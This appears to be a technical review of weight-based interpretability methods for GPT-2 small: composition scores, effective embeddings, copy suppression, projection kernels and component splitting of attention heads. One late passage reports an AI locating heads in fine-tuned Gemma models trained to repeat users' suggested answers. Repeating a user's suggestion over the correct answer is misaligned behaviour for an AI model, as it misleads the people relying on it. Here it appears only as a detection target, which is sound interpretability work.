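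The table can be zero even if the circuit works perfectly. For example, we can add three dimensions to the A B C A example for a "processed" copy of the current token and fill them using an MLP with three neurons. Each neuron multiplies one of the original token coordinates by 10 and applies GELU, and the MLP writes a tenth of the neuron's output to the matching new coordinate. GELU leaves 0 unchanged and 10 almost unchanged, so the copy is nearly exact.

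If the previous-token head instead copies the processed token, and the induction head matches it with the processed token in its query, the attention scores from the last A are still 0, 5, 0 and 0, and B still gets 0.98 of the attention. But the previous-token head doesn't read the original coordinates, so W_OV^1 W_E is zero, and so is every entry in the token table. The K-composition score is still 0.577, because its formula doesn't include the embedding. In this example, the two heads' weights are fine, and the error comes from the vectors at the ends of the table.

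Even without MLPs, raw embeddings can be an inadequate description of a head's input. In the two-layer model from *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, restricting only the induction heads' queries to raw embeddings restored just 51% of the loss.

### Starting from the first MLP

The usual fix is to replace each token's raw embedding with a vector taken after the first MLP. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a version of this to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people, repeat one as the giver and should end with the other. Three "name mover" heads appeared to copy the correct name to the output. To check this, the researchers took the residual stream at each name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's W_OV, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the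 time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The first MLP is unusually important in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they knocked out any other single MLP. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) suggests that the first MLP acts as a "further embedding". Why ablating it ruins the model is still on the list of open problems in *Circuits in the wild*.

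The repair also helps in other models. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) reports better results from OV circuits that include the first MLP, and uses them to find a head that maps an object to its broader category. The first MLP may do more than re-encode the token. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines heads in Pythia-1.4B that can turn "first" into "second". Some of the first-MLP neurons most important to this behaviour respond to numbers in a pattern that repeats every ten. A head that relies on such a pattern could look useless in a table built from raw embeddings.

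### Copy suppression in head 10.7

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed use of the repair. It studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

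McDougall and colleagues defined a token's "effective embedding" as the first MLP's output when attention is switched off. To justify leaving out the raw embedding, they subtracted it from the residual stream just after the first MLP and ran the rest of the model. On 3,000 documents, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers can do without the raw embedding. But the layer-0 heads were still active, so the test doesn't show that a vector computed from the token alone is enough.

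With effective embeddings, the weights gave clear results:

- **OV circuit:** For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token lowers its own logit so much that it is among the ten most suppressed. By chance, this would happen for about 0.02%. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of" and "the".
- **QK circuit:** The researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest attention score went to the same token as a source.

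The OV result also held on real text. When head 10.7 gave a source token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time.

The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, which preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. But they chose which source tokens to keep based on the model's predictions during the run, so this figure doesn't test the QK table. When they instead calculated attention using only the part of the query input that lies along each source token's unembedding vector, they recovered 25%. Including similar words and fitting a scale and a bias for every token raised this to 61%. The weights are good evidence of what head 10.7 does, but they are less useful for predicting how strongly it acts in a given text.

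McDougall and colleagues also tested the repair. They took cases where head 10.7 was especially useful, selected the two source tokens with the most attention, and kept only the part of the key input that lay along the effective embedding. Attention to these tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. They then repeated the test with a vector taken from just before head 10.7 in a run where every token could attend only to itself and the start token. This vector includes the later MLPs but no context, and attention fell by a median of 0.06. Because they had picked tokens with high attention, almost any error in the key would tend to lower that attention. Still, an account that assigns one vector to each token loses a substantial part of the attention.

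The versions of the repair differ in what they include:

| Vector used for a token | Raw embedding | Context from layer 0 | Later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' stream after the first MLP | yes | yes | no |
| McDougall and colleagues' effective embedding | no | no | no |
| Embedding plus first-MLP output, in *Improving Transformers* | yes | no | no |
| McDougall and colleagues' context-free stream | yes | no | yes |

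Wang and colleagues' version requires running the model on sentences, so their copying test is not purely weight-based.

### Has anyone tested the repair on induction heads?

None of these studies tests it on the link between a previous-token head and an induction head. Wang and colleagues wrote that they ran out of time to check the copying and K-composition of their induction heads in the weights. *Circuits in the wild* lists two relevant open problems, reverse-engineering an induction head in a non-toy model and reverse-engineering head 4.11 from its parameters. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour partly because weight and eigenvalue analysis is much more complicated in large models with MLPs.

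The closest test concerns Q-composition between other heads. McDougall and colleagues multiplied a name mover's W_OV by the W_QK of later heads, with effective embeddings at both ends. The product showed that when a name mover copies a name, negative heads such as 10.7 attend more to that name and "backup" heads attend less. Consistent with this, removing the name movers makes the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. The product therefore gave the right direction of effect, but it was incomplete because the name movers also affected later heads through parts of their output unrelated to the name's unembedding vector.

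A student could try the same with heads 4.11 and 5.5. If E is the matrix of effective embeddings, the student would compute E^T W_QK^2 W_OV^1 E one row at a time, where superscript 1 refers to the earlier head, 4.11, and superscript 2 to the later head, 5.5. If the circuit matches tokens, the largest entry in each row should often be on the diagonal. In a random table, this would happen in about one row in 50,257. The student should also try unrelated pairs of heads, because if their diagonals are just as strong, the result isn't evidence of induction. A weak diagonal wouldn't rule out the circuit, given what the effective embedding omits.

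### Context that one vector per token misses

Layer 0 already mixes information between tokens. Kamoda and colleagues split its attention scores into six terms. Four pair a token or position at the destination with a token or position at the source, and two come from the query bias. The token-to-token term is often high when the two tokens are pieces of the same word or name. For "iens", the source token with the highest score in heads 0.4 and 0.7 is " sap", as in "sapiens". For " Jackson", head 0.7 gives high scores to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

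In real text, the vector at "iens" can therefore depend on whether the word is "sapiens" or "aliens", but the effective embedding is the same for both. If the current token is the "iens" of "aliens", a table built from effective embeddings predicts equally good matches with an earlier "sapiens" and an earlier "aliens", even if the model distinguishes the two.

A table with one row per token can't represent a match of two or more tokens, so it could hide a difference between two induction heads in GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits attention outputs into simpler features and examines the ten most associated with each head. Head 5.1 seemed to specialise in matches of at least two tokens, as in "A B C … A B", while head 5.5 mostly matched just one.

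The later MLPs matter too. Head 4.11 reads the outputs of MLPs 1 to 3 as well as MLP 0. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do their task with any single MLP after MLP 0 knocked out, but not with all of them knocked out at once.

### Values that carry position

*Induction heads* explains that a head can't move positional information through its values if position enters only the queries and keys, as in ARENA's model. GPT-2 small adds position embeddings to the residual stream, so its heads can move that information.

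GPT-2 small seems to use this ability. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, induction heads and duplicate-token heads act at the second mention of the repeated name. Later heads, called S-inhibition heads, read their output and steer the name movers away from that name. To find out what the earlier heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. Changing the position information reduced the model's preference for the right name at least 88% as much as making the same change to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

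So the induction heads in this task mainly pass later heads information about where the name occurred, not which token to predict. An OV table from tokens to logits can't show this. To see it, the student would have to multiply W_OV by position vectors and follow the result into the values of the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the duplicate-token heads' OV matrices copy position vectors.

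Position vectors also change with depth. At layer 0, Kamoda and colleagues could show from weights alone that attention favours nearby tokens because the learned position vectors combine a steady trend with a wave. In attn-only-2l, position vectors are also enough to make head 0.3 attend most to the previous position, as *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* reports. Head 4.11, however, relies mainly on position information that earlier layers wrote to the stream. Multiplying its W_QK by the original position vectors could therefore miss the behaviour it is known for, just as a table of raw embeddings could miss what the head copies.

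### One matrix for embedding and unembedding

In GPT-2 small, W_U is the transpose of W_E, so the OV table for raw embeddings is W_E^T W_OV W_E. A head that only passes a vector along unchanged can therefore look as if it copies.

Suppose the tokens Ann and Bob have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a head has W_OV = [1 0; 0 1]. If the embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, the OV table is [1 0; 0 1], each token raises its own logit, and the eigenvalue copying score is 1. If the model instead has a separate unembedding, W_U = [0 1; 1 0], because Ann and Bob tend to follow each other, the same head gives the table [0 1; 1 0], with eigenvalues 1 and −1 and a score of 0. A high copying score in the tied model may therefore mean only that the head preserves raw embeddings, perhaps for a later head to use.

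Starting from the first MLP reduces this problem, because the two ends of the table are no longer the same matrix. A head must convert the MLP's output into the direction of the right unembedding vector. The MLP's output could still resemble the raw embedding, so the student should check how similar it already is to that unembedding vector.

Tying also affects QK tables. Head 10.7 appeared to attend to the token that the model was predicting, but with tied matrices, a head that only matches similar vectors could produce the same result. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with effective embeddings as both queries and keys. The diagonal was much weaker, so head 10.7 isn't just matching identical tokens. Head 3.0 showed the opposite pattern, as expected for a duplicate-token head.

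When the embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, each diagonal entry of the direct path W_U W_E is the squared length of a token's embedding, so the path always raises the current token's logit. McDougall and colleagues considered the theory that negative heads develop to suppress this repetition. But they also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which have separate matrices, so tying can't be the whole explanation.

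### Composition through other components

A composition score measures only the direct route from one head to another. Suppose a head writes only to the first coordinate of the residual stream, an MLP uses that coordinate to write to the second, and a later head's keys read only the second. The product W_QK^2 W_OV^1 is zero, so the K score is zero. Yet the later head couldn't find its target without the first head, a dependence called indirect composition.

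Components between the two heads can also cancel a direct connection. If the first head writes 1 to a coordinate that the later head reads, and an MLP then adds −1, the later head receives nothing, but the score is unchanged. Elhage and colleagues found hints of such cancellation in trained models, where some neurons' output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

The number of indirect routes between two heads grows with the distance between their layers. Only MLP 4 can relay information from head 4.11 to head 5.5, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. From a head in layer 0 to one in layer 5, a route can pass through or skip each of five MLPs, and can pass through one of 12 heads or none in each of the four layers between. That gives 2^5 × 13^4 = 913,952 routes, and the composition score measures one of them.

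In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, previous-token heads such as 4.11 affect the keys of the induction heads, which affect the values of the S-inhibition heads, which affect the queries of the name movers. A student who multiplied only the matrices of head 4.11 and name mover 9.9 would see none of these steps. If the intermediate heads pass information on through their values, the student can include their W_OV matrices in the product. But here the first step changes where the induction heads attend, so a single product can't cover the whole chain because of the softmax.

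To trace routes through an MLP, researchers can replace it with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP using features that are rarely active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applies this to GPT-2 small's "greater-than" circuit, which helps the model choose a later year to complete a date range. Using only the weights, the paper connects features in the first MLP through head 9.1 to features in MLP 10. The strongest connections involved two-digit numbers, as expected. Transcoders restore part of the path expansion, but they only approximate the MLP and must be trained on the model's activations. Researchers also have to run the model to find which features are active in a particular text.

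Causal tests don't always separate direct from indirect composition either. Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure the direct effect of one head on another, but they included routes through MLPs and excluded only those through other heads. A pair of heads can therefore have a large "direct" effect in path patching and a low composition score, even if both measurements are correct.

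## Composition scores in GPT-2 small compared with causal tests

To check whether composition scores identify real connections in GPT-2 small, a student needs connections that researchers have established by running the model. Wang and colleagues provide several in their circuit for choosing between two names, including one between previous-token heads and induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues later used the heads in that circuit to compare composition scores with another measure, the projection kernel.

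### How path patching found the previous-token heads

The correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The induction heads act at the second "John" and attend to "went", the token after the first "John". They can do this if an earlier head has written information about "John" at the position of "went".

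Wang and colleagues searched for that earlier head by path patching. For each candidate, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the sentence and on a version with three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"). Save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again with all heads fixed at their saved outputs, but give the candidate its output from the altered version. Record the keys that the induction heads would now compute at "went".
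3. Run the original sentence once more with only those keys replaced, and let everything after them change. Measure how far the logit of "Mary" falls relative to that of "John".

If the induction heads rely on the candidate, their key at "went" now contains "Bob" instead of "John" and no longer matches the query.

Two heads, 4.11 and 2.2, had a significant effect. A separate test supports this result, since they are also the two heads that attend most to the previous token on random text. Removing them from the circuit also worsens performance. With 2.2 already removed, removing 4.11 lowered the average gap between the two names' logits from 2.28 to 1.31.

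The same search through the induction heads' queries found no significant effect. Olsson and colleagues reported pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, which works through queries, but the model doesn't seem to depend on it for these sentences.

This is good evidence of K-composition, but it covers less than a composition score does. The researchers reported one combined effect for the induction heads' keys, so it doesn't show how much head 4.11 contributes to 5.5 and how much to 6.9. They used 15 sentence templates and measured only effects on the choice between names. Later heads can also hide an effect by compensating for it. Removing all three name movers reduced the gap between the names by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The "direct" effects also include routes through MLPs, and the researchers didn't check the connection in the weights.

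### A search through 9,504 pairs

GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers, and each layer pair has 144 pairs of heads, which makes 9,504 head pairs. Each head pair has a Q, K and V composition score, so a student has 28,512 scores to look through. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 head pairs and 432 scores.

The usual response is to list the 20 highest scores of each kind. This list covers 14% of the pairs in the two-layer model but only 0.2% in GPT-2 small, and it has 20 entries however many connections the model has. If the scores of unrelated pairs followed a normal distribution, the twentieth highest of 9,504 would be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. Among 144 unrelated pairs, the expected number scoring that high would be only 0.3.

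Real connections are also rarer among the candidate pairs in GPT-2 small. In ARENA's model, head 0.7 feeds two induction heads, so two of the 144 pairs are real. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues name two previous-token heads and four induction heads (two of them weak), which gives at most eight real pairs. Suppose a student uses a threshold that includes every real pair and 1% of the others. The student would get two real pairs and one or two false ones in ARENA's model, but up to eight real pairs and about 95 false ones in GPT-2 small.

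A short list can miss real connections as well. In the same circuit, four S-inhibition heads affect the queries of three name movers. Those 12 pairs alone would fill more than half of a Q list, and they serve just one kind of sentence.

### The projection kernel

A composition score gives more weight to directions with large singular values, so a few strong directions can dominate it. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 small by splitting the squared score into its 4,096 terms, one for each combination of a written and a read direction. In most of the highest-scoring pairs of heads, the first 10 to 100 terms made up most of the total.

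Their alternative, the projection kernel, comes from Hamm and Lee (2008). It keeps the directions and discards the sizes. For K-composition, it compares two 64-dimensional spaces: the one the earlier head can write to through W_O, and the one the later head reads through W_K. Choose a unit vector in each space so that the angle between them is as small as possible, and call this angle θ_1. Then choose another two vectors, each at right angles to the one already chosen in its space, again with the smallest possible angle between them. After 64 steps, this gives 64 principal angles. The projection kernel is

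PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i

Each direction that both heads use adds 1 to the kernel, and each direction at right angles to everything in the other head's space adds 0. The kernel can therefore range from 0 to 64.

We can compute the kernel without finding the angles. If the columns of U and U' are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two spaces, the kernel is ‖U^T U'‖². We can also get it from the composition score by setting all of both heads' singular values to 1, computing the score, multiplying it by 64 and squaring the result. For a perfect match between equal channels, this score is 0.125 and the kernel is 64.

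In the A B C A circuit, if the previous-token head also writes 10 in an unread seventh dimension whenever it attends to A, the K-composition score drops below its chance level. The kernel falls only from 3 to 2.01, which is still above its chance level of 3²/7, or 1.29. It stays high because the directions for B and C still match perfectly, and only the direction for A now points almost entirely into the unread dimension.

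The kernel still depends on the units of the stream. Measuring the seventh dimension in units a hundred times larger raises the kernel to 2.99, although the model hasn't changed. Folding LayerNorm rescales the stream's dimensions in a similar way, so it could change the kernel a lot, but in GPT-2 small the kernel hardly changed. Across all kinds of weight pairing, the kernel's values before and after preprocessing had an average correlation of 0.989, while for composition scores the correlation fell as low as 0.546.

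Discarding the sizes also has a drawback, because a direction in which a head writes a thousandth of its usual output counts as much as its strongest one. If two heads communicate through a few strong directions, the other 60 or so can obscure them. Merullo and colleagues found that a small number of directions can give high composition scores between heads in this circuit. Like the composition score, the kernel can't distinguish attending to a matching token from avoiding it.

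For random spaces in GPT-2 small, the kernel averages 64²/768, or 5.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. When Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weights of the same kind, such as two heads' keys, the average over all pairs was 7.65, more than 20 standard deviations above chance. Trained heads use some parts of the stream more than others, so almost any pair can look significant against this baseline. The researchers advise caution with such significance tests.

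### Which known heads do the two measures find?

In attn-only-2l, the kernel identified both links from previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, while the composition score identified only one. But the kernel was small for the second-strongest induction head, so either that head works in some other way or the kernel does not detect its connection.

In GPT-2 small, the two measures rank most pairs similarly but disagree about the highest ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed rank correlations between them, first over all pairs and then over pairs in the top 3% by either measure:

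| | All pairs | Top 3% by either measure |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | 0.885 | −0.251 |
| K-composition | 0.844 | −0.110 |
| V-composition | 0.866 | 0.186 |

Some of this drop in correlation comes from how the pairs were selected. Pairs that enter the top group only because of a high composition score tend to have a lower kernel than the others there, and pairs that enter only because of a high kernel tend to have a lower composition score. If two normally distributed measures have an overall correlation of about 0.87, this selection alone reduces it to roughly 0.1 or 0.2. The V correlation is therefore about what selection alone would produce, but the negative correlations for Q and K suggest that the measures do disagree among the top pairs.

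To judge which is better, the researchers labelled 36 of the 144 heads as belonging to a known class, such as previous-token heads or name movers. They then counted the labelled heads in the three top-20 lists (60 entries in all). Given the layers of the labelled heads, 578 of the 9,504 pairs have two labelled heads, so 60 random pairs would include 3.6 of them on average.

| | Both heads labelled | At least one labelled |
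|---|---|---|
| 60 random pairs (expected) | 3.6 | 26 |
| Composition score | 3 | 20 |
| Composition score, folded and centred weights | 0 | 9 |
| Projection kernel | 18 | 42 |
| Projection kernel, folded and centred weights | 17 | 41 |

By this count, choosing the 20 highest composition scores of each kind does no better than picking pairs at random. Choosing the top 30 of each kind looks slightly better, since 10 of the 90 pairs had two labelled heads, compared with 5 or 6 expected by chance. Many of the other entries involved unlabelled heads in early layers, and the V list linked layer 1 with layer 11. Matrix size may contribute to this, because W_QK is largest in layer 0 and shrinks with depth while W_OV grows.

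The individual entries are more informative than the totals. In the kernel's Q list, S-inhibition head 8.10 has high values with name mover 9.6 and two backup name movers. Path patching had already shown that 8.10 affects the name movers' queries, so the weights and a causal test both indicate this connection. None of these pairs is in the composition score's top 30. Both measures' K lists include pairs of previous-token heads and induction heads, but the composition score's list has fewer.

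V-composition scores agreed least with the causal tests. In path patching, duplicate-token and induction heads affected the values of the S-inhibition heads, but the kernel's V list contains none of those pairs. Its only entry with two labelled heads links name mover 10.0 to backup head 11.3. The pairs may be missing because the S-inhibition heads mainly receive a position, which may need few dimensions. Two heads that shared four directions exactly and were otherwise random would have a kernel of about 8.7 out of 64, not far above chance.

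Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which each have about half a billion parameters and 24 layers. Both handle position differently from GPT-2 small. This time they measured how early the labelled heads appeared in the full ranking of pairs, using the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if the labelled heads all come first, and roughly equal to their share of all heads if the order is random.

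| | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (approximate) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Q: composition score | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.140 |
| Q: projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.358 | 0.247 |
| K: composition score | 0.352 | 0.157 | 0.275 |
| K: projection kernel | 0.451 | 0.283 | 0.369 |
| V: composition score | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| V: projection kernel | 0.289 | 0.164 | 0.137 |

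The kernel does better on Q- and K-composition in all three models, and neither measure does well on V-composition. For K-composition, the kind that the two-layer exercises teach, the composition score in GPT-2 small is clearly better than chance over the whole ranking, but its top-20 lists are poor. The simplified score that Singh and colleagues used, which leaves out half of each head's matrices, does slightly better on average than the original in all three models.

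The kernel works best for finding heads of the same class. The six labelled induction heads in GPT-2 small form 15 of the 10,296 possible pairs. When the researchers ranked all pairs by the overlap of their key weights, the area was 0.685 for the kernel and 0.066 for the composition score, compared with about 0.001 for a random order. Induction heads therefore read their keys from much the same part of the stream. A student who has found one induction head by running the model could use the kernel to look for others. But the composition score did better for previous-token heads.

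### Head 4.7, a possible relay

Yamagiwa and colleagues call head 4.7 a hub because it has high kernel values with many other heads. They matched each earlier head with the later head it overlaps most, and added the kernel value to the later head's total. Head 4.7 had the highest total in the model for V-composition. They also matched each later head with the earlier head it overlaps most, and added the value to the earlier head's total. By this measure, 4.7 ranked first for K-composition, well ahead of 4.11 in second place.

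Many earlier heads thus write where 4.7 reads its values, and many later heads read their keys where 4.7 writes. The researchers guessed that 4.7 is an identity head, which attends to its own position and passes on the information there. On repeated random tokens, it gave its own position 36% of its attention, the sixth-highest share in the model. Nearly all the other heads with high shares are in the first two layers. BLOOM-560M also has two identity heads that look like hubs, 5.2 and 6.3.

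It isn't clear what such a relay would be for. The residual stream already carries every earlier output forward at each position, so later heads could read those outputs without 4.7. The head might amplify them or convert them to a form that later heads can use. It might also simply write in directions that most heads read, in which case its high scores wouldn't indicate any particular connection. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave the question open. Removing 4.7 and measuring the change in later heads' attention would be a good first test.

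Head 4.11's second-place rank calls for similar caution because it is the best source for many later heads' keys, including heads that nobody has classified as induction heads. If a student finds a large kernel between 4.11 and an unfamiliar head, it may reflect information about the previous token that has nothing to do with induction.

### Does agreement with labelled heads show that a connection is used?

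Labels describe individual heads, not the pairs that composition scores measure. Two labelled heads can each perform their function without passing information between them, so a list full of labelled heads isn't necessarily a list of working connections.

The comparison itself provides strong evidence of this. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tried linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, two general measures of how alike two matrices are. Neither measure changes if we rotate all the directions that one head writes and leave the other head alone, so neither can detect whether a later head reads what an earlier one writes. Yet 22 of the 60 pairs in the linear CKA lists had two labelled heads, as did 19 in the Procrustes lists and 18 in the kernel's. On V-composition in GPT-2 small, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity had areas of 0.409 and 0.428, well above the kernel's 0.289.

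The heads in these lists are concentrated in the last layers. Labelled heads are more common there (13 of the 36 heads in the last three layers), so a measure that gives late heads higher scores will rank many labelled heads highly even if it doesn't reflect communication at all. This explanation fits the kernel less well, because its lists also contain earlier heads such as 4.11.

Twenty-four of the labels come from Wang and colleagues, and the other 12 come from attention patterns on repeated random tokens. Eight of the 24 are for backup heads, which take over only when the researchers remove the name movers. Using attention patterns added heads without causal evidence and dropped heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which had some. Path patching had shown that these three heads affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, but their attention to repeated random tokens was too weak to keep their labels.

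Head 5.6 is labelled a previous-token head because it gives 42% of its attention to the previous position. The kernel's K list connects it with induction heads, but path patching didn't pick it out. Because 5.6 is in layer 5, the only induction head it could have fed in that test was 6.9. The test didn't include 7.2 and 7.10, the other labelled induction heads it could feed, so it neither confirms nor rules out those connections.

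A missing label is also not evidence against a pair. Wang and colleagues found that removing some sets of heads affected their circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits, so the circuit leaves out parts that the model uses. Some of the unlabelled heads in the composition-score lists may well affect the model's output on other kinds of text. Yamagiwa and colleagues make the same point and suggest testing both measures on circuits for other tasks.

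A better comparison, which the kernel study did not include, would patch the pairs themselves. A student could take the 20 pairs with the highest K scores by each measure, choose random pairs from the same layers as controls, and use path patching to replace the earlier head's contribution to the later head's keys. Repeated random tokens would be a good input for testing induction, and ordinary text could be used to test connections that serve another purpose. If the high-scoring pairs had larger effects than the controls, the score would be useful for finding connections.

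### Can a language model name copying heads from weights alone?

Claude always found the induction head in Kundu's three character-level models, but its search was much easier than a student's would be in GPT-2 small. Each of Kundu's models had 24 heads and 216 head pairs, while GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 9,504 pairs.

The number of extra heads it named depended on the model. It named only the single measured induction head in every attempt for the model trained on romanised Japanese, but added the same three extra heads in every attempt for the Python model. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed and extra heads, was 0.70. In the original study, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra listed exactly the measured copying heads in three similar models, but some of those models had more copying heads to find.

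Kundu also tried a larger model, Gemma 3 270M, which has 18 layers with four heads each. Each of three pairs of fine-tuned copies had one model trained to answer correctly and one trained to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude had the weights, including the embedding, and multiplied out OV circuits to find heads that copy answer labels such as "A" or "3". In all six attempts, two for each pair, it identified the model that repeats suggestions.

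Locating the behaviour was harder. Claude named heads 16.3, 17.2 and 17.3, and Kundu checked them on 200 new prompts. To pass, a head had to give the user's suggestion at least twice as much attention in the model that repeats it as in the other model, and at least 0.10 more. All six answers failed because the heads gave the suggestion only about 0.08 of their attention. When Claude could also look at attention patterns, it named 11.2 or 12.1 instead, and all six answers passed. The late heads might still copy the label to the output after 11.2 or 12.1 has fetched it. An attention test can't rule this out, and Kundu didn't ablate the late heads to check.

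## Splitting attention heads into smaller parts

Composition scores and the projection kernel give one number for each pair of heads. If a head has several unrelated roles, that number mixes the connections for all of them, and a connection that serves only one role can disappear in the average. Researchers have therefore tried to divide heads into parts that each have one role, sometimes from the weights alone but more often using text as well.

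### Heads with several roles

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have several unrelated roles. For each layer, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its input was the outputs of all 12 heads, joined end to end before multiplication by W_O, so every feature has a block of 64 numbers for each head. Treating each block as a vector, they measured a head's share of a feature by dividing the length of that head's block by the sum of all 12 blocks' lengths.

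For each of the 144 heads, they took the ten features in which the head had the largest share and looked at text that activates them. All ten features were closely related in 14 heads, but seemed unrelated in the other 130, or 90%.

"At least" is slightly too strong for this method. The true figure could be higher, because a head with ten related features could have another role outside them. But it could also be lower, because the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed what a head's ten features have in common.

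They checked one head, 10.2, without the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters in links that begin "pic.twitter.com/". When they removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time, removing 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss in both tasks. This is good evidence for what 10.2 does, but it covers only one of the 130 heads.

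Heads with the same label can also behave differently. On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the induction target when only one token matched. Head 5.1 gave the target less than 0.3 with one matching token, but more than 0.7 with two or more. The researchers then took real text with longer matches and changed all but the last matching token. Head 5.1's attention to the target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave it 0.43.

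### Splitting a head by its singular values

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested whether splitting heads into smaller parts makes composition scores more useful. They started with one connection for each kind of composition, all of which Wang and colleagues had already found by running GPT-2 small. The whole-head scores for these connections were not reliably higher than those for random heads.

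They then split each W_OV into its 64 channels, which they call components. Components are numbered from zero in order of decreasing singular value, so component 8.6.2 has the third-largest singular value in head 8.6.

| Composition | Earlier head | Later head | Did any components stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | S-inhibition heads, such as 8.6 | name mover 9.9 | yes, usually one per head |
| V | duplicate-token head 3.0 | S-inhibition head 7.9 | yes, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 |
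| K | previous-token head 4.11 | induction head 5.5 | no |

The score of component 8.6.2 with head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for the components of head 8.6. If the 64 scores followed a normal distribution, the highest would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average.

The algebra shows why splitting helps. Let M be the later head's matrix in the composition formula, and let component j of the earlier head write in the direction u_j, a vector of length 1. The component's score is

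score_j = ‖M u_j‖ / ‖M‖

The component's singular value s_j has cancelled, because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the formula. The whole head's score combines the 64 component scores:

score² = Σ_j s_j² score_j² / Σ_j s_j²

This is a weighted average of the squared component scores, in which the strongest components count most. Suppose all 64 singular values are equal, and 63 components score 0.036 (the chance level) while one scores 0.2. The whole head then scores 0.044. Trained heads' scores vary for many other reasons, so such a small increase is easy to miss. If the high-scoring component has a small singular value, the increase is even smaller.

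Splitting also partly solves the problem of output that nothing reads. In the seven-dimensional version of the A B C A circuit, the whole previous-token head has a K score of 0.099, but its components for B and C still score 0.577. The component for A scores only 0.057 because it writes the useful message and the unread output as a single direction, and singular values can't separate the two.

### What happens when a component is removed?

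To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value to zero, rebuilt W_O and W_V, and ran the model on sentences with two names. They measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name.

Removing the component with the highest composition score usually cut the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. These reductions are modest, but each edit removed only one of 64 components from one of four S-inhibition heads.

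In a second test, Merullo and colleagues kept only one component of each S-inhibition head. Keeping the components with the highest composition scores lowered the inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping those with the largest singular values lowered it to 0.04. The strongest part of these heads therefore isn't the part that controls head 9.9, which helps explain why whole-head scores missed the connection.

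The components seem to carry information about a name's position. The researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of the direction that component 8.10.1 writes. Positive multiples reduced head 9.9's attention to one of the two name positions, and negative multiples reduced its attention to the other, regardless of which name was there. The sparse autoencoder study found a similar signal earlier in the circuit, where the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 encoded whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and". Changing the names and the distances between them preserved 93% of these layers' contribution to the right answer, while replacing "and" with "alongside" preserved only 43%.

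Merullo and colleagues also tried longer lists. Each prompt lists several objects, then repeats the list in a different order with one object missing, and the model has to name the missing object. Setting three S-inhibition components to values chosen for the position of the correct object raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the values, so the experiment shows that these components can select an object but doesn't show that the model could have found the right values itself.

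### Searching for new connections

This is still weight-level analysis, because the components come from the weights alone, but the researchers already knew where to look. They also tried a less guided search, starting from component 7.9.6 and looking for heads on either side of it with high component scores. Several heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit stood out, but the researchers judged this by eye and began with a component they already knew. A student without that starting point would have to examine 608,256 scores for each kind of composition, 64 for each of the 9,504 pairs of heads.

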